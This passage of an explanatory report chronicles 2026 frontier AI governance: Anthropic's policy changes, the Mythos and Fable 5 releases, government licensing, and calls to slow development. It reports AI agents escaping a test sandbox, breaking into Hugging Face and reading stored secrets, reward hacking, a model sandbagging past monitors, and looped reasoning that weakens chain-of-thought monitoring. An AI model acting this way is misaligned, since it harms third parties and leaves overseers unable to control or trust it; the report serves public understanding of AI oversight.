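The revision also complicates the theory of decoupling, because Anthropic rewrote the policy to match what it was prepared to do instead of quietly ignoring it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers at the think tank GovAI, call this better than keeping a promise the company would not have honoured. They had never expected Anthropic to pause. They point out that the company lowered none of its safeguards and will now publish regular risk reports, which will cover some models it uses only internally. But Anthropic still sets its own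 goals and judges its own progress, and it has to bring in outside reviewers only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments as Anthropic did, but without publishing similar reports.

thezvi promised to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for long at real cost. In November 2026 it did delay training its latest model over safety concerns, as described in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, so investors at least did not think the delay would cost it much.

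### Who left in February, and why

Several prominent people left AI companies in early 2026, and news of their departures came out within about two weeks. Their reasons varied, though commentators often treated the departures as a single wave of protest.

| Who | Job | Reason given | Connection with release or pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma | Led safeguards research at Anthropic | Wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions, and planned to study poetry | Indirect. He named no model or decision |
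| Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta | Researchers at Anthropic | Wanted to start something new | None stated at the time |
| Zoë Hitzig | Researcher at OpenAI | Objected to advertising in ChatGPT | None. Her objection was to the business model |
| Ryan Beiermeister | Vice president of product policy at OpenAI | Dismissed, for disputed reasons | She had opposed a planned release |
| Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba | Co-founders of xAI | Thanked colleagues and spoke of moving on. Elon Musk described a reorganisation | None stated |

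Former xAI employees told The Verge anonymously that the company neglected safety, weeks after its chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. They also complained that xAI was stuck catching up with its rivals.

Beiermeister's case is the only one in the table that involved a specific release. Sam Altman had announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Beiermeister told colleagues she opposed the plan. She feared it would harm users, and doubted that OpenAI could keep the material away from teenagers or reliably block content about child exploitation. OpenAI dismissed her in January, after a leave of absence, for what it said was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had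 raised.

The public has not seen the evidence behind the allegation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. But her concern about teenagers had support. The *Journal* later reported that OpenAI's own advisers on well-being had opposed the feature, and that the company's age-estimation system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI postponed the feature, then shelved it indefinitely in March, according to the *Financial Times*.

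### The Pentagon's terms of access

On the day Anthropic revised its policy, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Hegseth gave him until that Friday to loosen restrictions on military use of Claude or risk losing a $200 million contract. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026) report in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that Anthropic would not give way on AI-controlled weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. They found no clear link between the meeting and the new policy.

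After Amodei refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline.

Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, and more than 30, including Google's Jeff Dean, later backed its lawsuit in a court brief. They were helping their employers' competitor, which staff had seldom done in disputes about safety testing. It probably helped that the limits were simple and that workers at any of the companies could face the same demand. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

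### Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into attacks. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test using known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced a working attack 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model did so twice in several hundred attempts.

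Anthropic gave model access to eleven named partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Delaying wider release made more sense here than it had for GPT-2, because companies can patch software.

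Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and then selling shelters against it. OpenAI had faced the same charge of publicity-seeking in 2019. Aisle, a start-up that sells AI security tools, reported that small, cheap models could spot some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But Aisle had shown those models the relevant pieces of code, where flaws are much easier to find than in a whole program.

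In a more independent test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos became the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result does not show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company, but it makes the danger hard to dismiss as an invention. Anthropic could still benefit from the attention and from not having to serve an expensive model to millions of people.

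Critics also objected that a private company was choosing who could protect themselves first. All eleven named partners were based in the United States. Many of them maintain software used worldwide, so others would benefit from their repairs, but a foreign bank or a small hospital could not check its own systems with the model. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that when Anthropic proposed admitting about 70 more organisations, the White House objected, partly because officials feared that the government would be left with too little computing power.

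Restricting access did not fully work, either. Bloomberg reported in April that a few unauthorised users had reached Mythos through a contractor's systems.

### Fable 5 and the hidden limit

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model of this class for the general public, on 9 June. It is the public version of a newer model, Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Anthropic said it was now confident that its safeguards would keep the dangerous skills from people who would misuse them. The system passed requests about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model and told the user it had done so.

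Without telling users, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about building frontier AI, such as designing the infrastructure for training large models. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card and estimated that the practice would affect 0.03% of traffic. Researchers found the paragraph within hours.

Goldman (2026) collected their objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the limit "anti-science". The policy analyst Dean Ball said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Neyshabur, by then a former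 employee, said he had been warning for eight months that things were heading this way, which, if true, probably means he started before he left.

Within about a day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible, but it kept the limit in place. This addressed the complaint that researchers could no longer trust the model's answers, since anyone whose request met the limit would now know to look elsewhere. It did not address Howard's objection. A limit on outsiders' AI research can't slow AI development much if the leading company exempts itself, although it may help that company stay ahead, which Anthropic thinks is good for safety.

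Unlike most system cards, this one led to a change in the release it described, because the disclosure was specific and Anthropic could alter the safeguard without retraining the model.

### The order of 12 June

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order created no licensing requirement, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have imposed one without authority from an existing statute or new legislation from Congress.

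Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 had been public for three days. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

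The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026). It therefore restricted internal deployment, which outsiders can seldom influence. The government reportedly acted after Amazon sent it a report on a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that exposed abilities of Mythos 5. Amazon, whose report apparently led to the withdrawal, is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells its models.

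According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The models returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks.

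Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst kind of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after the fact. Others suspected the government was taking revenge for the Pentagon dispute. The administration was hostile to Anthropic, which may have made it quicker to act, but a reported jailbreak of a model with Mythos's abilities was a plausible security concern in itself. The government's treatment of a company it got on with better is some evidence of whether hostility or security mattered more.

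### GPT-5.6

On 24 June Altman told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request. In a memo the next day he wrote that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

OpenAI confirmed the arrangement on 26 June but objected to it as a long-term practice. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the company cooperated because it thought this was the best way to reach a wider release, and warns that such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors.

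*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) argues that the GPT-5.6 case settled whether Anthropic was a special target. The case counts against the idea that revenge alone explains the June order. The two companies were still treated differently, since OpenAI had to delay some customers while Anthropic had to switch off a product that people were already using. This may be partly because OpenAI had not yet released its model.

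Critics with different politics described the new system in similar terms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it involuntary preapproval, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress later called the framework voluntary "in name only". A Lawfare analysis in October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, also treated it as licensing in practice. The case for some such power is reasonable, because a company that profits from a release should not be the only judge of whether it is safe. But the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. A company cannot prepare for a test if it doesn't know the standard, and the public cannot tell whether officials apply the same one to everyone.

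### Open weights after the withdrawal

In July, Anthropic replied to an open letter about open weights. Both sides of that older argument had a new example from the events of June. Customers who had built on Fable 5 lost access to it overnight through no fault of their own, which could not have happened with a downloaded model. But the government could respond to the reported jailbreak only because both models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled.

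## July to September 2026: the Hugging Face incident and the call to slow down

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. An agent is an AI system that works through a task without waiting for instructions at each step. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI admitted that the attack had come from its own tests, as Willison's timeline of the incident sets out. By mid-September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for slower progress.

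### What the agents did

OpenAI (2026) had been measuring how well two of its models could attack computer systems. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals to do such work and ran them in an environment without direct access to the internet. The agents got out of that environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

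OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, described a longer and wider problem. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team had noticed agents using the internet without permission about a month before the company's first security alert. A monitoring tool raised that alert on 27 June, and on-call staff traced it to the agents but decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded that it could have responded earlier.

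Training may have made the behaviour more likely. During one run, agents increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their surroundings when the tools they should have used weren't working, and the training process sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the original, copied the answer and received the reward for success.

Perrow's account of normal accidents fits the incident better than Vaughan's theory that groups come to accept a danger as normal. Staff saw warnings and carried on, as Vaughan's theory would predict, but a few weeks is a short time for that acceptance to develop. An imperfectly sealed test environment, training that rewarded workarounds and a misjudged alert combined while OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off. OpenAI responded by tightening its controls "at the cost of research velocity". If Perrow is right,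 the tighter controls should prevent a repeat of this accident, but a different combination of faults could still cause another.

### Why it changed minds

The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But researchers had long warned that a capable system might pursue a narrow goal by harmful means, and one had done so against a real company while its developer missed the signs. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

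It also became hard to blame OpenAI's carelessness alone. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models in its cybersecurity tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

People drew different lessons from the incident. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and he wanted defenders everywhere to have broad access to AI. His staff had used open-source models to investigate the attack. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, two members of Congress cited the incident when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. State lawmakers called this and similar behaviour a "warning shot" in *A Joint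 Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, although OpenAI had asked its models to carry out attacks and had weakened their refusals. A sceptic could argue that the incident therefore mainly showed poor containment, but poor containment explains only how the agents got out, not why they attacked Hugging Face.

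### What the letter asked for

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wanted the option to buy time, but said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately ...". thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the full text.

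Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow, without necessarily stopping. The signatories did not ask any company to do even that yet.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | AI laboratories, with governments to step in if they refused | The US government |
| Request | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Support work on ways to slow automated AI research |
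| When companies would slow down | Immediately | Only if someone later decided that they should |
| Who could sign | Anyone | Employees of frontier AI companies |

The letter does not mention Hugging Face, and the incident cannot be the letter's only cause. On 4 June Anthropic had already called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Some critics doubted that AI was about to start improving itself, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

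Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The comments signatories left beside their names show a wider range of views. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing meant.

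Such people could sign the same letter because it left open how pacing would work and when it would begin. The 2023 extinction statement had similarly attracted a broad group, though it proposed no action. Dean Ball had criticised the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for not explaining how to carry out a ban. By July 2026 he worked at OpenAI, and he signed this letter because he thought it would be negligent not to have a plan.

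Two outside groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode the year before.

### Who signed

The GitHub user akrolsmir saved the public list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on the day it appeared, when it had 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The count reached 1,224 on 29 July and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison noted that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had signed.

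| Employer | Signatories on the saved list | Share of the list | Rough share of the company's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | No estimate |

Andrew Trask calculated the last column by dividing slightly later counts of signatories by the number of employees on LinkedIn. For Google, he divided signatories from the whole company by the staff of Google DeepMind. Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees had not signed by that evening. Not signing on the first day doesn't necessarily mean opposition, but 97% of OpenAI's staff signed within days when they wanted Altman back in 2023.

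About a dozen signatories gave their title as vice president or some kind of chief. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Neither Altman nor Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is on the saved list. The other signatories are hard to sort by rank because most gave no title or called themselves a "member of technical staff", which can cover almost any rank. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, used that title. At least seven OpenAI signatories also worked on pretraining, so support extended beyond safety teams. A few recruiters and salespeople signed as well.

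Almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. Dozens of those worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed by name, so fear of an employer may not be the only reason people hid their names. Even so, the signatories were much more open than those of the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, which only Neel Nanda signed by name while working at one of the companies. Nanda signed this one too, but the later signatories took less risk because they were not criticising their employers.

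### When executives sign a protest

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Anthropic pointed to its own research from June. OpenAI said progress might one day be so fast that the world would need to pace it, and offered to help with work led by the US government. On 29 July Altman told reporters in Washington that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

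This was hardly a protest in Zald and Berger's sense, since the staff were asking the government for something their bosses also said they wanted. The executives may have meant it. As in the earlier payoff example, an executive whose company would lose by slowing down alone has good reason to keep racing while asking someone else to make all the companies slow down together.

A less generous explanation is that a company that helps write a petition can make sure the petition doesn't require it to do anything. Altman did not say which words OpenAI had influenced. But the executives could have promised to slow down if their main rivals did the same, as the hunger striker Michaël Trazzi had asked Hassabis in 2025. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he wanted laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government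 got involved.

The executives' support made it safer for staff to sign the letter, so a signature was weaker evidence of what a person would give up for a slowdown. But their support also made the letter more useful for coordination. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, argued that coordination becomes possible once people at every laboratory, and in both China and the United States, know that the others want to slow down too. A company can then be more confident that its rivals would join in, though it still has no way to check.

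### OpenAI pauses work on Astra, then releases it

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, was a more direct test, because the company had something to lose by delaying it. In August OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra, but said it would release the model eventually. Axios said this was possibly the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. Astra was still on hold on 26 August, when the technical report on the Hugging Face attack came out. OpenAI released the model eight days later, on 3 September.

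Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, so under its own framework the company could release it only after judging the safeguards adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. That week the public also learned that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that the company had not disclosed the takeover.

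The pause shows that a frontier company can slow down alone after its own accident, but a delay of weeks is not evidence that it would accept a lasting disadvantage against its rivals. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said people would need more than "a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in charge, and called on governments to stop the creation of superhuman, autonomous systems.

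### "An Alien Mind"

On 6 September, three days after Astra's release, OpenAI published two essays that seemed to conflict. One described how fast the company was automating its own research. According to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), by mid-August the company's agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human in the research organisation. A typical researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but admitted that it did not yet know how to get all the way to recursive self-improvement safely. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

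The other essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), explained why Pachocki wanted the industry to slow down. Developers grow AI systems through training more than they design them, so they cannot fully explain what a system has learned. They can teach a model to behave well in familiar situations, but cannot be sure it will behave well in new ones. They therefore depend on monitoring, and OpenAI's main method was to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Pachocki warned that this method was becoming less reliable, a problem that soon caused a separate dispute over Astra's design.

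He concluded that no laboratory had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were safety standards shared across companies, and he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to make those standards compulsory.

Pachocki also gave reasons to continue, and he thought the strongest was that people would need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI. Kahn calls this circular, since the answer to dangerous AI becomes more powerful AI. A trustworthy model could help protect a network, so the argument isn't quite circular. But it works only if developers can tell that the model is trustworthy, and Pachocki had just explained why this was getting harder. He accepted that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

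His account of OpenAI's strategy described a prisoner's dilemma. The company was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier, but he did not think greatly speeding up research was the right choice for the field as a whole.

### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and said he was leaving the industry. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had joined that year because he thought it was more careful, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). He wrote on X that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives".

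*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under. He did not claim that it was fake. Researchers could see the danger but continued because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone. He had signed "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier.

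Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed within about a day. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. That estimate is a personal judgement that nobody can check. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This statement is stronger evidence than his estimate, because he would be among the first to know of such a plan. In February he had defended Anthropic's record on its promise to pause.

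Coxon and Hubinger agreed on the danger but not on whether to stay. Objections inside Anthropic at first grew louder after Coxon left, though Hirschman would have expected the departure to weaken them. "Jacob took the group chat public," one employee wrote to colleagues, according to a *New York Times* report carried by The Irish Times. Six people told the *New York Times* that AI workers were now urging senior executives to pause development. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that companies needed to slow down. Pamela Mishkin, who had left OpenAI, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help employees hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged people who stayed to think about how to use their leverage.

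Leaving and speaking out, which Hirschman called "exit" and "voice", reinforced each other here, as he later accepted they could. Coxon publicly explained why he left, and because he left the industry altogether, no rival gained a researcher. But the newspaper's account relies on about a dozen employees and covers only a few days, so it can't show whether the pressure lasted.

That week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Anthropic told Coxon that it had always been open about the risks and had built some of the industry's strongest safeguards.

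### Amodei's three steps

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies needed to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could catch up. He had long thought a company could build AI carefully, succeed commercially and push its rivals to compete on safety, but he no longer believed this would be enough on its own.

His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, as models began to help build their successors. He also thought the attack on Hugging Face could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable and just as badly aligned. He warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

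Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Outside evaluators inside the companies.** They would have permanent access like an employee's, so that they could check whether a company followed its safety measures, report incidents and examine models during training. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. **Coordination among companies in democratic countries.** They would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with governments involved where necessary.
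3. **International coordination that includes authoritarian governments.** Amodei acknowledged that this would be much harder.

Anthropic's unilateral step does not slow anything down by itself, but it could make a joint slowdown easier by letting companies check on one another. This would require rivals to accept similar inspectors, who must be free to tell outsiders what they find.

Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would limit release rather than scaling, and it would do little about Amodei's main worry, since companies would still be using their best models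 internally to build better ones.

### If China does not stop

On the day Coxon resigned, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had rejected a pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter.

This is a good argument against the United States slowing down alone, especially as Chinese open-weight models were catching up. But the letter's signatories had asked for an international effort for that reason. Bessent assumed that China would refuse. Michael Thiessen, a Google engineer, wrote beside his signature that China had shown a desire to cooperate on safety. Governments could find out whether China would agree by negotiating with it, and some experts suggested an agreement like those on nuclear arms, with inspections on both sides.

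Bessent's second claim is harder to answer. If one lead could be decisive, neither country could safely wait to see whether the other was cheating. But the belief that a lead is decisive also makes the race more dangerous. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher, signed the letter because he feared this belief would drive governments to take terrible risks.

Washington also had an economic reason to hesitate. Roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios.

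### Self-interest and sincerity

Amodei acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect a company from its competitors. A slowdown could favour whichever company was ahead when it began. Dave Karpf, who regularly analyses essays by technology executives, pointed out that the leader was now Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted that Amodei's concern was genuine and agreed that commercial pressure made AI more dangerous, but he objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

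Some signatories had similar worries. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed despite firmly opposing regulatory capture, and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. This criticism applies most to Amodei's second step, because the leading companies would help set limits that smaller ones would later have to meet.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, instead accused technology companies of often saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. If he is right, this is evidence of insincerity, but it fits poorly with regulatory capture, because a company that wanted rules to burden smaller rivals might welcome audits it could afford more easily than they could.

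The claim that the warnings were mainly marketing is also doubtful. They made the companies' products sound powerful, but some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, apparently because they thought the warnings were bad for business. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible.

The strongest criticism was that the people calling for a slowdown kept developing AI. On 8 September, two days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Anthropic had filed a draft prospectus and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to expand.

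The prisoner's dilemma makes these executives' behaviour consistent but doesn't fully excuse it, because they could influence how the race was run. In November, thezvi argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encouraged other companies to race towards superintelligence by racing itself. Amodei's answer was that a successful company could set safety standards that others would copy, and that Anthropic had given up revenue and some of its lead for its mission. thezvi replied that a company could set that example from second place. If so, Anthropic could slow down somewhat and lose its lead without losing its influence over safety.

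## September to November 2026: the dispute over hard-to-monitor models and the OpenAI firings

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the company had built the model with a technique that leaves less of the model's reasoning in its written chain of thought. OpenAI relied on the chain of thought to monitor its models. A month later, the public learned that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers who wanted the whole industry to keep models' reasoning readable.

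### How a model can reason without writing

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which does some calculation and passes the result to the next. After the last layer, the model writes one token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer. An ordinary model goes through the stack once per token, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do before it has to write something. On a hard problem it needs more steps, so it writes down intermediate results and builds on them, and people can read what it wrote.

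A model with recurrent depth, also known as looping, sends the output of a later layer back to an earlier one and uses the same layers again before it produces text. For example, a 100-layer model looped twice might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model but need less memory, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

Looping can reduce how much a model writes. In a simplified example, a problem takes 1,000 steps that must happen in order, and each layer can do one step.

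| Design | Steps per token | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, used once | 100 | 10 |
| 100 layers, used twice | 200 | 5 |
| 100 layers, used ten times | 1,000 | 1 |

In the last case the model can answer without writing out any reasoning, so a monitor has none to read. Real models don't divide their work this neatly, and they often write more than they need to.

Astra's design appealed commercially because businesses were complaining about the cost of frontier models. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. Competitors would also find it harder to train models on reasoning that Astra never wrote down.

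### What OpenAI found in Astra

OpenAI itself reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter and less informative chains of thought. When Astra reasoned at length, monitors did about as well on most tests as they had with Sol. If told to, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors reliably detecting it, although a specialised monitor that saw its actions as well as its reasoning caught almost all attempts at sabotage.

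The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra competition mathematics problems and did not let it write out any reasoning. Astra could solve about half of the problems the institute rated at 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve about half of those rated at 3.6 minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. The institute also had limited time and did not test whether Astra would evade a monitor.

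OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless called Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors had flagged serious misbehaviour in Astra about half as often. That could mean Astra behaved better or was harder to catch. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, objected that some of OpenAI's evidence for alignment came from reading a chain of thought that had become less informative. OpenAI's case is stronger where it relies on Astra's actions, because monitors that saw only actions worked better on Astra than on its predecessor.

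OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied to The Information's story within hours. He called the reporting confused and wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In the example above, that would be at most a move from the first row to the second. Doubling the number of layers in an ordinary model would have the same effect.

OpenAI attributed the loss of monitorability mainly to Astra's greater intelligence, and said it had neither intended the change nor trained the model to hide its reasoning. According to the LessWrong post, intelligence is probably not the whole explanation, because the decline was much steeper than earlier models suggested it would be. OpenAI could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without loops, but outsiders can't, because the company has not published the design. The post also points out that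 OpenAI's explanation would be worse news, because a company can remove a loop but can hardly avoid making its models smarter when that is its goal.

### Fear of a precedent

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who runs Guidelight AI Standards, wrote that if the story was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, thought it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Some critics softened their criticism after Pachocki's reply. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of AI, had called the report "very bad if true" but then called the smaller change great news.

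Kahn reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent it set for other companies. Once a company has made looping work, it can run the loop more times to get a better model, and its competitors will be tempted to do the same. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned that OpenAI could increase the recurrence until chain-of-thought monitoring was useless. OpenAI promised in the system card not to let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models were aligned, but it did not say where the limit was. An unstated limit would be even easier to move than the one NASA's engineers relaxed when they accepted slightly more O-ring damage after each successful flight.

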